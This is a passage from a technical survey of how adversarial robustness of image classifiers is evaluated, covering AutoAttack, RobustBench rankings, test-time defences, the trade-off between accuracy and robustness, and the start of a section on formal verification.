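Pintor and colleagues included two models as controls, an undefended network with 0% accuracy under attack and an adversarially trained one with 48%, and found no sign of attack failure for either. For k-winners-take-all, two signs of failure remained on some images even after the repairs to the attack, which suggested that the measured accuracy of 9% was still too high. Tramèr and colleagues' earlier attack, which averaged over ten times as many random points, had reduced accuracy to less than 1%.

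An attack's strength can depend heavily on its loss. Against defensive distillation, the self-adjusting PGD attack left 99% accuracy with cross-entropy but 0% with a loss based on differences between logits. Against the weakness-based detector, cross-entropy was the stronger choice, leaving 3% accuracy rather than 68%. An evaluator who had tried only one of these losses would have badly overestimated one of the two defences.

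Pintor and colleagues also tested six newer robust models with this attack, and on all six it sometimes failed even with no limit on the size of the perturbation. They call the evaluations of these models unreliable, which is too strong a conclusion because they ran the unlimited attack on only ten images per model and it searches far beyond 8/255. Such a failure is a good reason to try another loss, but it doesn't show that the accuracy at 8/255 is much too high. Pintor and colleagues also point out that a model can show none of the six signs and still not be robust.

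### When the attack breaks the rules

An attack can also make a defence look weaker than it is. *Gradient Masking All-at-Once* initially reported that "Ensemble everything everywhere" had about 4% accuracy under attack on CIFAR-10 and below 1% on CIFAR-100. Stanislav Fort, one of the defence's developers, could not reproduce this with his own code, which tracked the size of each perturbation. He examined the attackers' code and found that its perturbations exceeded the allowed size (Fort 2025, *A Note on Implementation Errors in Recent Adaptive Attacks Against Multi-Resolution Self-Ensembles*).

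The attack ran PGD in up to 20 rounds. The program limited the perturbation in each round to 8/255, but measured it from the image at the start of that round, so the second round could add another 8/255 to the image altered in the first. When Fort ran the code, the largest change was 15.8/255 after two rounds, 23.6/255 after three and 30.5/255 after four. After 20 rounds it could reach 160/255, enough to hide the original image in noise. None of Pintor and colleagues' six signs would reveal this error, because they all concern attacks that fail.

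The attackers acknowledged the mistake in December 2024, and their corrected attack left 11.3% and 13.8%. The error affected only the final stage, so the earlier results, up to and including averaging over randomness, stayed the same. The defence was therefore somewhat more robust than first reported, but still far weaker than its developers had claimed.

Fort used his own attack within the budget on a larger version of the defence and measured more than 20% accuracy on CIFAR-100. He calls this result preliminary, and it is only an upper bound on the defence's robust accuracy. He also argues that some successful attacks change what people see, citing a lecture audience that mostly agreed with the model's new labels for two altered images. But two images and a short list of possible answers are too little evidence to estimate how often this happens.

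Zhang and colleagues now save the adversarial examples and check them with a separate script. Such a script compares each altered image with its original, computes the largest difference between corresponding colour values, and rejects the altered image if this exceeds the budget of 8/255. Because it doesn't use the attack's code, it can't repeat an error in how that code keeps track of the starting image. Anyone with the saved images can run the same check.

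### An audit with mislabelled training images

A newer kind of test seems to show that standard evaluations miss most failures. Jung and Szyller (2026), in *Auditing Adversarial Robustness with Training-time Canaries*, deliberately mislabel a few training images, which they call canaries, and then try to restore the true labels by attacking the trained model. To choose the images, they first train a reference model on the original data. For each image, they compute the true class's lead m(x) over the strongest wrong class and estimate how small an attacker could make it:

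$$s(x)=m(x)-\varepsilon\,\|\nabla_x m(x)\|_1$$

This is the linear formula for an ℓ∞ attack. They take the images with the lowest scores, relabel each one with its strongest wrong class to make a "canary", and train a new model. They then run 20 steps of PGD towards the true label on every canary whose false label the model has learned.

For an adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network with 500 canaries (1% of the training set), the ordinary attack success rate was 36.82%, and the attack restored the true label on 91.10% of the learned canaries. Jung and Szyller conclude that the canaries expose failures that standard evaluation largely misses.

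But the two percentages measure different things. The ordinary rate is the share of correctly classified test images that the attack makes the model get wrong. Accuracy fell from 81.16% to 51.31%, so this rate is about 37%. The recovery rate covers only the 337 canaries whose false label the model had learned, and it measures how often the attack makes the model give the true label instead. These images still show the original object, so the attacker pushes the model towards an answer that the picture supports. They were also all chosen because they were probably close to a decision boundary.

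A control experiment in the same paper shows how much this selection matters. Jung and Szyller matched each canary with an ordinary training image of the same class and a similar score, and left its label unchanged. The model assigned the strongest wrong class to 119 of these 500 images. The attack restored the true label on 118 of the 119, and on average needed a smaller perturbation than for the canaries (2.82/255 against 3.87/255). Mislabelling therefore changed how often the model made the mistake, but recovery was even easier without it.

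Recovery also depends on how thoroughly the model has learned the false label. When Jung and Szyller put ten copies of each canary in the training set instead of one, the share of false labels that the model learned rose from 25.0% to 60.2%, while recovery fell from 65.6% to 35.9%. This makes it harder to compare defences by their recovery rates. TRADES had a recovery rate of 64.29% and had learned 98.0% of the false labels, while the network with a recovery rate of 91.10% had learned 67.4%. TRADES may have the lower rate because it learned the false labels more thoroughly, not because it is more robust.

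The 36.82% and 91.10% figures both come from 20-step PGD at 8/255, so the gap between them is no evidence that the ordinary attack was too weak. For a fairer comparison, one could attack correctly classified images with equally low scores and see how often the model changes to a wrong answer.

The audit is more informative for certified defences, because a single recovery within a certified distance would contradict the proof. Jung and Szyller looked for such a case in two certified defences and found none.

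## How much robustness does the defence itself add, and at what cost?

Nearly all the robustness of mixup inference, one of the thirteen defences that Tramèr and colleagues re-examined, came from the underlying network. An evaluator has to attack the network without the defence to find out how much robustness the defence adds.

### A fair comparison

If the defence is an add-on to a finished network, the evaluator can measure its effect by removing it. If it is also used in training, the evaluator has to train a second network without it, using the same design, data and training time.

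Let a_D be the defended model's accuracy under attack and ρ_D its true robust accuracy, and let a_B and ρ_B be the same quantities for the base model. Attacks miss some errors, so each measured accuracy is too high by some amount e. The measured gain is then

$$a_D-a_B=(\rho_D-\rho_B)+(e_D-e_B)$$

If the attack misses errors on 2% of the images for the base model and on 12% for the defended one, the defence appears to add ten percentage points more robustness than it does. Defences often make attacks less effective, so this mistake usually overstates the defence's benefit.

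The evaluator should therefore attack the defended model at least as hard as the base model, and test every altered image on both. Images made against the base model can expose errors in the defended model that the defence hides from gradient-based attacks. Those made against the defended model can reveal errors in the base model that the direct attack missed. Overlooking these errors would make the defence's contribution look too small.

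Transferring images in this way is easy to get wrong. By default, AutoAttack returns the original image if its attack fails or if the model already misclassifies that image, so most of the images it returns for a robust base model are unaltered. Croce, Gowal and colleagues (2022) showed the effect on a defence called SODEF in *Evaluating the Adversarial Robustness of Adaptive Test-time Defenses*. The base model had 53.9% accuracy under AutoAttack, and SODEF had 60.9% on the images from that attack. When they instead ran a PGD attack with an adaptive step size on the base model and transferred all the altered images, including those that had not fooled it, SODEF's accuracy fell to 52.2%.

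### Nine defences that adapt to each input

SODEF was one of nine defences in the study, all of which do extra computation on each input at test time, either to clean the image or to adjust the network. The table compares each defence with its base model on CIFAR-10. The attack budget was 8/255 for all but the defence that corrects activations, which was tested at 2/255. The last column gives the running time relative to the base model.

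| What the defence does | Developers' result | Base model | With defence | Change in points | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Passes features through a layer designed to settle at a stable point (SODEF) | 57.8% | 53.9% | 52.2% | −1.7 | 2× |
| Alters the image to raise the loss for all classes | 65.7% | 63.0% | 61.0% | −2.0 | 46× |
| Alters the image to raise confidence in the predicted class | 79.2% | 66.6% | 66.6% | 0 | 8× |
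| Alters the image until a detector finds it normal (AID-purifier) | 52.7% | 49.3% | 43.8% | −5.5 | 40× |
| Alters the image so that transformed copies have similar features | 63.8% | 59.4% | 58.4% | −1.0 | 407× |
| Moves the image one step towards what a discriminator finds normal | 65.1% | 7.7% | 12.6% | +4.9 | 4× |
| Corrects the activations in each layer | 50% | 0% | 5.6% | +5.6 | 59× |
| Alters the image so that two transformed copies get similar outputs | 51.0% | 0% | 3.7% | +3.7 | 518× |
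| Adds noise, removes it with a generative model and averages ten runs | 69.7% | 0% | 33.7% | +33.7 | 176× |

None of the five defences built on an adversarially robust model made that model more robust. Croce and colleagues conclude that four of them weakened it, but some of the differences are small. A change of two percentage points on 1,000 test images is 20 images, and the defence that raises the loss for all classes barely changed the robustness of two other base models. Except for AID-purifier, the evidence that these defences add nothing is stronger than the evidence that they do harm.

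One of the defences with zero gain makes the network more confident in the class it already predicts. This almost never changes the prediction, so the errors remain, and the zero gain was predictable without running an attack. However, the defence flattens the scores that PGD and Square Attack rely on. An attack that uses only labels left 66.6% accuracy with or without the defence, and adversarial images transferred from the base model lowered both figures to 63.7%.

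AID-purifier shows how the choice of base model can create a gain. It reduced robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 but raised it from 10.5% to 29.1% on SVHN, a set of photographed house numbers. A longer attack cut the SVHN figure to 25.0%. The SVHN base model was poorly trained, since ordinary adversarial training can exceed 40% on the same data. A defence should therefore start from the best base model that standard methods can produce.

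The last defence in the table raised an undefended classifier's robustness from zero to 33.7%, an exception to Croce and colleagues' description of the remaining gains as minor. However, the attack had only ten steps, and a longer one might lower the figure. The defence also multiplies the running time by 176, while adversarial training gives more robustness without that slowdown.

A randomised defence also needs to be tested with its randomness fixed, because the random component can add robustness, or hinder the attack, even if the rest of the defence does nothing. The defence that compares the features of transformed copies chooses its transformations at random. When Croce and colleagues fixed the transformations, its accuracy fell from 58.4% to 56.4%, three points below the base model.

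Croce and colleagues ask researchers to weigh any gain in robustness against the extra computation. They add that slow inference could become an advantage if it forced attackers to use even more computation than the defender.

### Add-ons to adversarially trained networks

Papers on newer defences more often include this comparison. In *A combination of noise and bilateral filters achieve supralinear and scalable adversarial robustness*, Stalder, Grewe and colleagues (2026) added random noise to each image, then repeatedly applied a filter that smooths the image while keeping its edges sharp. They adversarially trained the same network with and without this step, on the same amount of data. Under standard AutoAttack, the step raised accuracy from 58.28% to 67.24%. When the attack averaged over the noise, the defended network's accuracy was 62.36%, which reduced the gain from about nine points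 to about four.

Bartoldson and colleagues' best network scored 73.71% under standard AutoAttack. Stalder and colleagues' largest network scored 0.6 points higher, but the averaging attack reduced its accuracy to 73.00%. The remaining gains may also be overstated. Stalder and colleagues suspect that the filter masks gradients to some extent, and their largest network applies it 100 times at test time. With an attack designed to avoid the masking, they found a smaller gain that appears real.

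MeanSparse is a more prominent case, because models using it had the highest robust accuracy in all four RobustBench rankings that Bunzel examined. After adversarial training, it modifies the network to replace internal values close to a feature's average with that average, on the theory that these small variations help an attacker more than they help the classifier. In the first reported results, it raised the best CIFAR-10 score from 71.07% to 72.08%. On Bartoldson and colleagues' network, it raised accuracy under AutoAttack from 73.71% to 75.28%, while clean accuracy fell slightly, from 93.68% to 93.6%.

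That gain is 157 of the 10,000 test images. It is worth checking because replacing a range of values with one number makes the gradient zero within that range, as rounding does. AutoAttack includes Square Attack, which needs no gradient, but Carlini and colleagues warn that existing attacks and their default settings were tuned on existing defences and may work poorly on a new one. A suitable test would use BPDA to pass gradients through the replacement step, attack the unmodified network as well, and try all the resulting images on both networks.

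No independent test of this kind seems to exist yet. *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* (Wang, 2026) re-attacked a MeanSparse network for ImageNet and measured 58.5% accuracy at 4/255, but did not adapt the attacks to MeanSparse. The gain is plausible because MeanSparse lacks randomness and slowness, two of the features that made the nine test-time defences hard to attack. But several of those defences had also reported gains of only a few points, and none of those gains survived.

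Wang tested a further add-on, which reclassifies each image by its distance to a typical set of features for each class. The tests included attacks on the original classifier and on a smoothed copy of the new one, as well as Square Attack. The add-on raised accuracy by 0.4 to 5.6 points on all the adversarially trained models in the study, including two points on the MeanSparse network. But Wang fine-tuned only the modified models on adversarial examples. Separating the effect of the add-on from that of the fine-tuning would require fine-tuning the original classifiers for the same time.

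### Does robustness have to cost accuracy?

Adversarially trained networks usually make more mistakes on unaltered images than ordinary ones. In *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy*, Tsipras and colleagues argued that this can be unavoidable. Their example uses a kind of data that Tramèr and Boneh later adapted. One feature, x₀, matches the label with probability p. Many weak features together identify the label almost perfectly, but an ℓ∞ attacker can reverse all of these weak features.

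If a classifier has a clean accuracy of 1 − δ on such data, then

$$\text{robust accuracy}\le\frac{p}{1-p}\,\delta$$

For p = 0.9, a classifier with 98% clean accuracy can have at most 18% robust accuracy. A classifier that uses only x₀ has 90% clean accuracy and 90% robust accuracy.

The theorem shows that some data force this choice, but it doesn't show that photographs do. Pang and colleagues replied in *Robustness and Accuracy Could Be Reconcilable by (Proper) Definition* (2022) that the usual definition of robustness creates the conflict, because it requires the same answer for every input within the budget, even where the evidence for the label changes. The evidence does change in the example, where the attacker reverses nearly all of it. Such changes probably explain less of the accuracy loss on CIFAR-10, since Bartoldson and colleagues judged only about 7% of the test images unrecognizable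 after an attack at 8/255.

Bunzel compared 186 robust models from RobustBench with ordinary models to measure how much clean accuracy robust models lose in practice. The table gives the average difference in clean accuracy between the robust models and ordinary models of a matching design. Only 90 of the 184 available matches are exact; the others use a related design.

| Dataset and budget | Robust models | Mean clean accuracy | Gap in points, all matches | Gap in points, exact matches |
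|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ℓ2 of 0.5 | 20 | 91.8% | −3.5 | −4.0 (9 models) |
| CIFAR-10, ℓ∞ of 8/255 | 98 | 87.5% | −7.6 | −7.9 (41 models) |
| ImageNet, ℓ∞ of 4/255 | 30 | 73.1% | −8.5 | −8.5 (30 models) |
| CIFAR-100, ℓ∞ of 8/255 | 38 | 66.6% | −17.5 | −14.0 (10 models) |

The CIFAR-100 gap of 17.5 points is probably too large. Bunzel puts the most robust CIFAR-100 model, with 75.13% clean accuracy, 20.21 points below its match, implying that the match scored 95.34%. Bunzel gives the same figure for this substitute design on CIFAR-10, a much easier task. An ordinary network of a similar but smaller design scores 80.75% on CIFAR-100, only 5.6 points above the robust model. The exact matches avoid this problem, but there are only ten of them.

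Even exact matches don't isolate the effect of adversarial training, because the ordinary models' scores come from other publications with other training methods. About a quarter of the robust CIFAR models also used extra training data, which may hide part of the loss of clean accuracy. That loss has shrunk, however. On CIFAR-10 at 8/255, robust models published in 2018 and 2019 had a mean clean accuracy of about 87%, compared with 93.2% for those from 2023 and 91.4% for those from 2024. So some of the earlier loss was avoidable, whatever the theorem implies about the rest.

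Whether the cost is worth paying depends on how often attacks happen. The CIFAR-10 models tested at 8/255 have a mean robust accuracy of 53.4% and lose 7.6 points on clean images, while an undefended model gets almost nothing right under attack. If every mistake costs the same, the average robust model makes fewer mistakes overall only when attackers alter more than about 12% of the inputs:

$$\frac{7.6}{7.6+53.4}\approx 0.12$$

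In security applications, a mistake that an attacker chooses usually does more damage than an ordinary one, so the break-even share is lower.

### Counting refusals

If a defence is allowed to refuse inputs, it could refuse all of them. No attack could then make it give a wrong answer, but it would be useless. An evaluation therefore has to report how often the defence refuses unaltered inputs, and count those refusals against it.

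Suppose a classifier labels 950 of 1,000 clean images correctly, and a detector then refuses 50 images, 40 of which the classifier would have labelled correctly. The system now gives 910 correct answers on the 950 images it accepts. Accuracy on accepted images rises from 95% to 95.8%, but that figure leaves out the 40 correct answers that users lose. As a share of all 1,000 images, correct answers fall from 95% to 91%.

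A 5% refusal rate on clean inputs is high when attacks are rare. If one input in 1,000 is an attack, a detector that catches every attack and refuses 5% of clean inputs will refuse about 50 legitimate inputs for each attack it stops. Two defences are comparable only if they refuse the same share of clean inputs, and the base model should be allowed to refuse that share too. The simplest control is a base model that refuses the inputs on which it is least confident.

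The evaluation also needs a rule for scoring refusals of altered inputs. If a spam filter sends doubtful messages to a person, refusing an attacker's message is a success. But if the attacker wants to block someone else's legitimate input, a refusal achieves the attacker's goal, and the evaluation should count it as a failure of the defence.

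## What do standard benchmarks measure?

Developers often test their own defences with attacks they chose and tuned themselves, so two published scores seldom come from the same test. *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks* (Croce and Hein, 2020) proposed AutoAttack, a fixed test with nothing for the evaluator to tune. The RobustBench leaderboard uses it to rank models.

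### The four attacks in AutoAttack

The first two attacks are versions of PGD that set their own step size, called APGD. An APGD attack starts with steps of 2ε, large enough to cross the whole permitted range, and checks its progress at fixed points. In a run of 100 steps, the checks come after steps 22, 41, 57, 70, 80, 87, 93 and 99. The attack halves its step size if either of these conditions holds:

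- Fewer than 75% of the steps since the last check raised the loss.
- The best loss has not improved since the last check, and the attack did not halve its step size then.

After halving its step size, the attack returns to the best point found so far. The large early steps explore the permitted region, and the small later ones refine the best result. Each move also includes a quarter of the previous move, which smooths the path.

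The two versions use different losses. One uses cross-entropy, whose gradient can vanish when a network's logits are very large. The other uses the difference-of-logits ratio (DLR):

$$\mathrm{DLR}(x,y)=-\frac{z_y-\max_{i\ne y}z_i}{z_{\pi_1}-z_{\pi_3}}$$

Here z_y is the logit of the correct class, and z_π1 and z_π3 are the highest and third-highest logits. The loss is negative when the answer is correct and positive when it is wrong. If the logits are 5, 3 and 1 and the first class is correct, the loss is −(5 − 3)/(5 − 1) = −0.5. Multiplying all the logits by a million scales the numerator and denominator equally, so neither the loss nor its gradient changes. Adding a constant to every logit also leaves the loss unchanged, because the constant cancels in both the numerator and the denominator.

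AutoAttack uses a targeted form of this loss, which aims at a chosen wrong class t:

$$\frac{2\,(z_t-z_y)}{2z_{\pi_1}-z_{\pi_3}-z_{\pi_4}}$$

The denominator has to change because the old one would hold the loss at −1 whenever the correct class ranks first and the target third, leaving the attack no gradient to follow. The attack runs once for each of the nine highest-scoring wrong classes, which are all the wrong classes in CIFAR-10.

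Croce and Hein compared APGD, which adapts its step size, with fixed-step PGD on 43 models trained against ℓ∞ attacks. With cross-entropy loss, average accuracy was 54.84% under the best fixed-step version and 54.00% under APGD. With the untargeted DLR loss, the figures were 50.47% and 48.53%. Changing the loss therefore lowered accuracy more than changing the step-size rule did.

The third attack, FAB, searches for the nearest misclassified input and again targets nine classes. The fourth, Square Attack, needs no gradients and gets 5,000 queries per image. Each attack runs only on the images where the earlier ones failed, and an image counts as robust only if all four fail. Robust models therefore take more computation to test than weak ones. In ℓ∞ tests by Scionis and colleagues, AutoAttack used 192 forward and backward passes per image on a model with 0% robust accuracy and 6,691 on one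 with 67.8%.

### What happened to published scores

Croce and Hein ran AutoAttack on 49 deterministic models from recent papers. For 48 of them, it found lower accuracy than the developers had reported. The difference exceeded 10 percentage points for 13 models and 30 points for 8. For the remaining model, AutoAttack came within 0.03 points of a result that took 180 restarts of PGD.

The table gives the accuracy of five of the models under each attack. The first four are CIFAR-10 models tested with a perturbation limit of about 8/255, and the last is an MNIST model tested with a limit of 0.3.

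| Defence | Developers' result | APGD, cross-entropy | APGD, targeted DLR | FAB | Square Attack | All four |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial training (Mądry and colleagues) | 47.0% | 44.8% | 44.3% | 44.8% | 53.1% | 44.0% |
| Bilateral adversarial training | 58.6% | 59.1% | 33.6% | 31.2% | 64.2% | 29.4% |
| Jacobian regularization | 15.5% | 2.1% | 0.5% | 58.1% | 71.4% | 0.3% |
| k-winners-take-all | 52.4% | 40.0% | 32.3% | 79.3% | 20.4% | 18.5% |
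| Adversarial training, MNIST | 89.6% | 90.6% | 90.6% | 93.7% | 88.6% | 88.5% |

On Mądry and colleagues' CIFAR-10 network, accuracies under the three gradient-based attacks are within half a point of each other. On the other CIFAR-10 models, at least one attack fails badly. FAB found no adversarial examples for k-winners-take-all, so the model's accuracy under that attack stayed at its clean value of 79.3%. Across all 49 models, targeted DLR was the most dependable attack, never more than 12 points behind the best single attack, while cross-entropy was up to 89 points behind. The attacks also succeed on different images, so the combined accuracy for bilateral adversarial training is lower than its accuracy under any single attack.

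For randomised defences, AutoAttack also found lower robust accuracy than all nine published results that Croce and Hein checked, by more than ten points in seven cases. For these tests they averaged 20 gradients at each APGD step and left out FAB, whose adversarial images lie so close to the decision boundary that a little randomness can restore the correct answer.

### Which models RobustBench admits

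Croce and colleagues built RobustBench around the models that AutoAttack can test reliably. A model must meet three conditions:

1. Its gradients with respect to the input are generally not zero. Otherwise the evaluator needs a substitute such as BPDA, which has to suit the particular defence.
2. It is deterministic.
3. It doesn't run an optimization loop on each input, because computing gradients through such a loop is difficult or very expensive.

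RobustBench excludes randomised models for several reasons. Their answers can change between runs, so robust accuracy needs a different definition. Randomness also weakens standard attacks, and expectation over transformation (EOT) doesn't always solve the problem. The paper accepts that randomness can bring real robustness, and says the rules will be relaxed if someone develops a reliable standard test for these defences. Until then, the leaderboard leaves out DiffPure and every other defence that draws fresh noise for each input.

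Developers must also publish a paper and share the trained model with the organisers, who run AutoAttack themselves. Anyone can submit the result of another attack. The leaderboard has one column for accuracy under AutoAttack and another, called "best known", for the lowest accuracy that any attack has achieved.

AutoAttack now prints a warning that its accuracy result may be too high whenever Square Attack lowers accuracy by more than 0.2 points beyond the gradient-based attacks. The idea came from testing the k-winners-take-all defense, where Square Attack lowered accuracy by more than ten points after the gradient-based attacks. Running Square Attack 30 times instead of once lowered it further, from 18.5% to 7.4%.

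The flag misses two of the four CIFAR-10 models at 8/255 whose scores other attacks have lowered by more than one point. It marks k-winners-take-all and SODEF but not the two models that use MeanSparse. The leaderboard records an APGD attack with BPDA on those two, and MeanSparse's small gains were a reason to run this kind of test. The table shows these results and one from RobustBench's CIFAR-100 ranking.

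| Dataset and network | Without MeanSparse | MeanSparse, AutoAttack | MeanSparse, APGD with BPDA |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, WideResNet-94-16 | 73.71% | 75.28% | 73.10% |
| CIFAR-10, RaWideResNet-70-16 | 71.07% | 72.08% | 68.94% |
| CIFAR-100, WideResNet-70-16 | 42.66% | 44.78% | 42.25% |

All three gains disappear, so there is no longer any evidence that MeanSparse makes the networks more robust. It may not make them weaker either, since the same altered images might also expose new errors in the original networks. Bunzel lists 75.28% for the most robust CIFAR-10 model, but that is the score under AutoAttack alone. The best upper bound on that model's robust accuracy is 73.10%.

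### The best scores and what raised them

Bartoldson and colleagues' network led the CIFAR-10 ranking by best known accuracy in April 2026. The table also lists the leaders of the other rankings, including those for ImageNet and ℓ2, which come from the model list that Croce and colleagues maintain.

| Dataset and budget | Clean accuracy | Best known robust accuracy | Network |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ℓ∞ of 8/255 | 93.68% | 73.71% | WideResNet-94-16 |
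| CIFAR-10, ℓ2 of 0.5 | 95.54% | 84.97% | WideResNet-70-16 |
| CIFAR-100, ℓ∞ of 8/255 | 75.22% | 42.66% | WideResNet-70-16 |
| ImageNet, ℓ∞ of 4/255 | 78.62% | 59.68% | Swin-L |

None of the models in these rankings comes from a paper dated later than 2024, so better models may exist that nobody has submitted.

Mądry and colleagues' method scores 44.04% on the same CIFAR-10 ranking. The leading models still use variants of adversarial training, but with far more data and larger networks. RobustBench's notes on training data make it possible to follow one network design, WideResNet-70-16, through several years:

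| Year | Network | Additional training images | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | WideResNet-70-16 | none | 57.14% |
| 2020 | WideResNet-70-16 | real photographs | 65.87% |
| 2021 | WideResNet-70-16 | 1 million synthetic | 64.20% |
| 2021 | WideResNet-70-16 | 100 million synthetic | 66.10% |
| 2023 | WideResNet-70-16 | 50 million synthetic, from a better generator | 70.69% |
| 2024 | WideResNet-94-16 | 300 million synthetic | 73.71% |

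The first two models come from the same paper, so extra photographs probably explain most of the nine-point difference between them. The quality of synthetic images seems to matter as well as their number. Training on 50 million images from a newer generator gave better results than training on 100 million from an older one, though the training recipes also differed.

Network size has a similarly large effect. With 100 million synthetic images, one group reached 58.50% with a small ResNet-18, 63.38% with WideResNet-28-10 and 66.10% with WideResNet-70-16. The 2024 leader trained on 6,000 times as many synthetic images as CIFAR-10 has training photographs, but the leaderboard doesn't count synthetic images as extra data. It also doesn't record computation, which increases with both the number of images and the size of the network. A higher rank can therefore reflect more computation instead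 of a better method.

### Measuring the attacks

A standard test also needs correct code. AttackBench, by Cinà and colleagues, ranks attack implementations by how close each comes to the best result of all of them combined. It compared 102 attacks on nine CIFAR-10 and ImageNet models, giving each attack the same query limit. For every image, it takes the smallest successful perturbation that any attack found. The robustness curve computed from these distances, called the attack frontier, is the lowest curve that the whole pool of attacks can produce, although the true curve may be lower still.

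Let A_a be the area under the curve that attack a produces, A\* the area under the frontier, and ε₀ the budget at which the frontier reaches zero. The attack's score is

$$\mathrm{AOI}(a)=\frac{\rho(0)\,\varepsilon_0-A_a}{\rho(0)\,\varepsilon_0-A_*}$$

where ρ(0) is clean accuracy. Suppose clean accuracy is 90% and the frontier reaches zero at a budget of 10. A useless attack would then leave an area of 9. If the area is 4 under the frontier and 4.5 under the attack's curve, the attack scores 4.5/5 = 90%.

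On CIFAR-10, APGD scored 90.9% in the AdvLib software library and 26% in the ART library. Cinà and colleagues attribute such gaps to details like the number of restarts and the choice of loss. Two papers that report accuracy "under APGD" may therefore have used attacks of very different strength.

Scionis and colleagues used the same score to build sets of attacks that trace whole robustness curves. Their algorithm starts with an empty set and repeatedly adds whichever attack, or longer run of an attack, raises the average score most per extra query. They built the sets on 17 defended models and compared them with AutoAttack on 13 others. The table shows results for their largest set, which can use up to 12,000 queries per image.

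| Norm | At least as strong as AutoAttack over the whole curve | At least as strong at the usual budget | Mean accuracy relative to AutoAttack at the usual budget |
|---|---|---|---|
| ℓ1 | 13 of 13 models | 10 of 13 | 0.6 points lower |
| ℓ2 | 12 of 13 | 13 of 13 | 1.5 points lower |
| ℓ∞ | 10 of 13 | 5 of 13 | 0.2 points higher |

The largest gap was on an ImageNet model trained against ℓ∞ attacks and tested with ℓ2 changes of up to 3. Its accuracy was 20.3% under AutoAttack and 15.5% under the new set. For the ℓ∞ budgets that RobustBench uses, however, AutoAttack was slightly stronger on average.

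The whole-curve comparison also somewhat favours the new sets. Their attacks come from the pool that defines the frontier, and AutoAttack does not. AutoAttack tests one budget at a time, so Scionis and colleagues ran it at ten budgets and joined the results with straight lines. The new sets contain only gradient-based attacks, and Scionis and colleagues acknowledge that these sets are unsuitable for defences that mask gradients. AutoAttack includes Square Attack for such cases.

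### Ranking defences without choosing a budget

Rankings at a single budget are unstable. Under ℓ2, 17 of 20 CIFAR-10 models moved at least five places, and under ℓ∞, all ten ImageNet models moved at least two. The ℓ2 test overstates how unstable RobustBench's rankings are, because it mixes models trained against four different norms and RobustBench does not.

Scionis and colleagues propose ranking defences by their whole curves. For each image, they take the largest distance to an error that any of the models achieves. The curve computed from these distances, called the defence frontier, describes an imaginary model that is as robust on each image as the best real model for that image. The Defense Optimality Index (DOI) is the area under a model's own curve divided by the area under this frontier.

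The area under a robustness curve equals the mean distance to an error, so the index is easy to compute by hand. Suppose model A has distances of 2, 6 and 4 on three images, and model B has distances of 5, 3 and 1. The frontier takes the larger distance for each image, so its distances are 5, 6 and 4 and their mean is 5. Model A's mean is 4 and model B's is 3, so their indices are 80% and 60%.

Models can rank differently by index than by accuracy at a single budget. The CIFAR-10 model with the highest ℓ∞ index, 87.7%, ranks third at 8/255, with 66.7% accuracy. The two models ahead of it have accuracies of 67.9% and 67.8% but indices of just under 84%. The third-ranked model must therefore be more accurate than they are at budgets above 8/255, where the case for assuming that the correct label is unchanged is weaker.

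The index avoids choosing one budget by weighting all budgets equally, up to the point where the frontier reaches zero. A drawback is that robustness to changes so large that people would give a different label counts as much as robustness to faint changes. A model's index can also change when someone adds a new model to the pool, so Scionis and colleagues fixed and published a reference pool. For an application with a known limit on the attacker, accuracy at that limit is more useful than the index.

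The curves can save computation, because further attacks can only lower them. If a new model's curve after 4,000 queries lies below an established model's curve after 12,000, Scionis and colleagues reject the new model without further tests. This is sound only if the established model's curve is close to its true robustness, since a stronger attack might lower that curve too.

### Should the test stay fixed?

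A fixed test makes scores comparable and takes little effort. An adaptive attack can take an expert days or weeks and has no natural stopping point. AutoAttack needs a few lines of code and gives nearly the same result whoever runs it. AutoAttack would have corrected almost all of the 49 published results without anyone studying the defences. Croce and Hein therefore recommend it as a minimum test for new defences, but don't claim that it is the strongest possible attack.

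It also seems to be accurate for ordinary adversarially trained networks. For 11 such models on the CIFAR-10 leaderboard, the developers added a further attack that aims at many wrong classes, which lowered the scores by at most 0.13 points.

The main objection to standard benchmarks is that developers can come to design defences around a test they know. RobustBench acknowledges this risk and invites adaptive attacks partly for that reason. It can happen without any cheating. If a developer tries 20 versions of an add-on that has no real effect on robustness and keeps the one with the highest accuracy under AutoAttack, that version is likely to be the one that obstructs AutoAttack most. The same selection happens across a field if researchers publish mainly the defences that rank highest.

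MeanSparse fits this pattern, whether or not its developers intended it to. It led the ranking under AutoAttack and raised no warning flag, but lost its advantage when someone adapted the attack. The flag can't rule out such cases because it only compares AutoAttack's components with one another. A gap of one or two points under AutoAttack is therefore fairly good evidence of a difference in robustness when two networks differ only in their training data or size, but weak evidence when one of them has a new component that could interfere with gradients.

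Attacks can also overfit to a benchmark. Researchers have tested new attacks on Mądry and colleagues' CIFAR-10 network so often that, when Croce and colleagues compared the best results, the top two attacks differed by only 0.03 points. A new attack has little room to do better on that network, and an attack tuned to it may work poorly on others. RobustBench offers its models for download so that researchers can test a new attack on dozens of defences.

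## How can a program prove that no adversarial example exists?

A proof that an image has no adversarial example within the budget has to cover every permitted change, so failed attacks aren't enough. Programs called verifiers look for such proofs. A verifier takes a network, an image and a budget, and returns a proof, an adversarial example or no answer.

A verifier is sound if it never returns a proof when an adversarial example exists. It is complete if, given enough time, it always determines whether one exists. Incompleteness is the less serious flaw because it only leaves some robust images without a certificate, while an unsound verifier can certify a model that an attacker can fool.

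### Interval bounds and linear bounds

Consider a small network with two inputs, two hidden units and two classes. Its margin, meaning the correct class's lead over the wrong one, is

$$m=\mathrm{relu}(x_1-x_2)-\mathrm{relu}(x_1+x_2-1)+0.3$$

where relu(v) is v if v is positive and 0 otherwise. For the input (1, 0.5), both hidden units equal 0.5 and the margin is 0.3, so the answer is correct. An ℓ∞ budget of 0.1 lets x₁ range from 0.9 to 1.1 and x₂ from 0.4 to 0.6. The network is robust on this input if the margin stays above zero for all of these values.

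Interval bound propagation (IBP) works out the lowest and highest value of every unit, one layer at a time. Here each hidden unit lies between 0.3 and 0.7, so the margin is at least 0.3 − 0.7 + 0.3 = −0.1. Because this bound is negative, IBP can't certify the input. The bound is sound but too pessimistic, because it combines the first unit's minimum of 0.3, which occurs only when x₁ is 0.9, with the second unit's maximum of 0.7, which occurs only when x₁ is 1.1.

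Linear bounds keep track of inputs that several units share. Both hidden units stay positive throughout the permitted range, so relu changes nothing and the margin is

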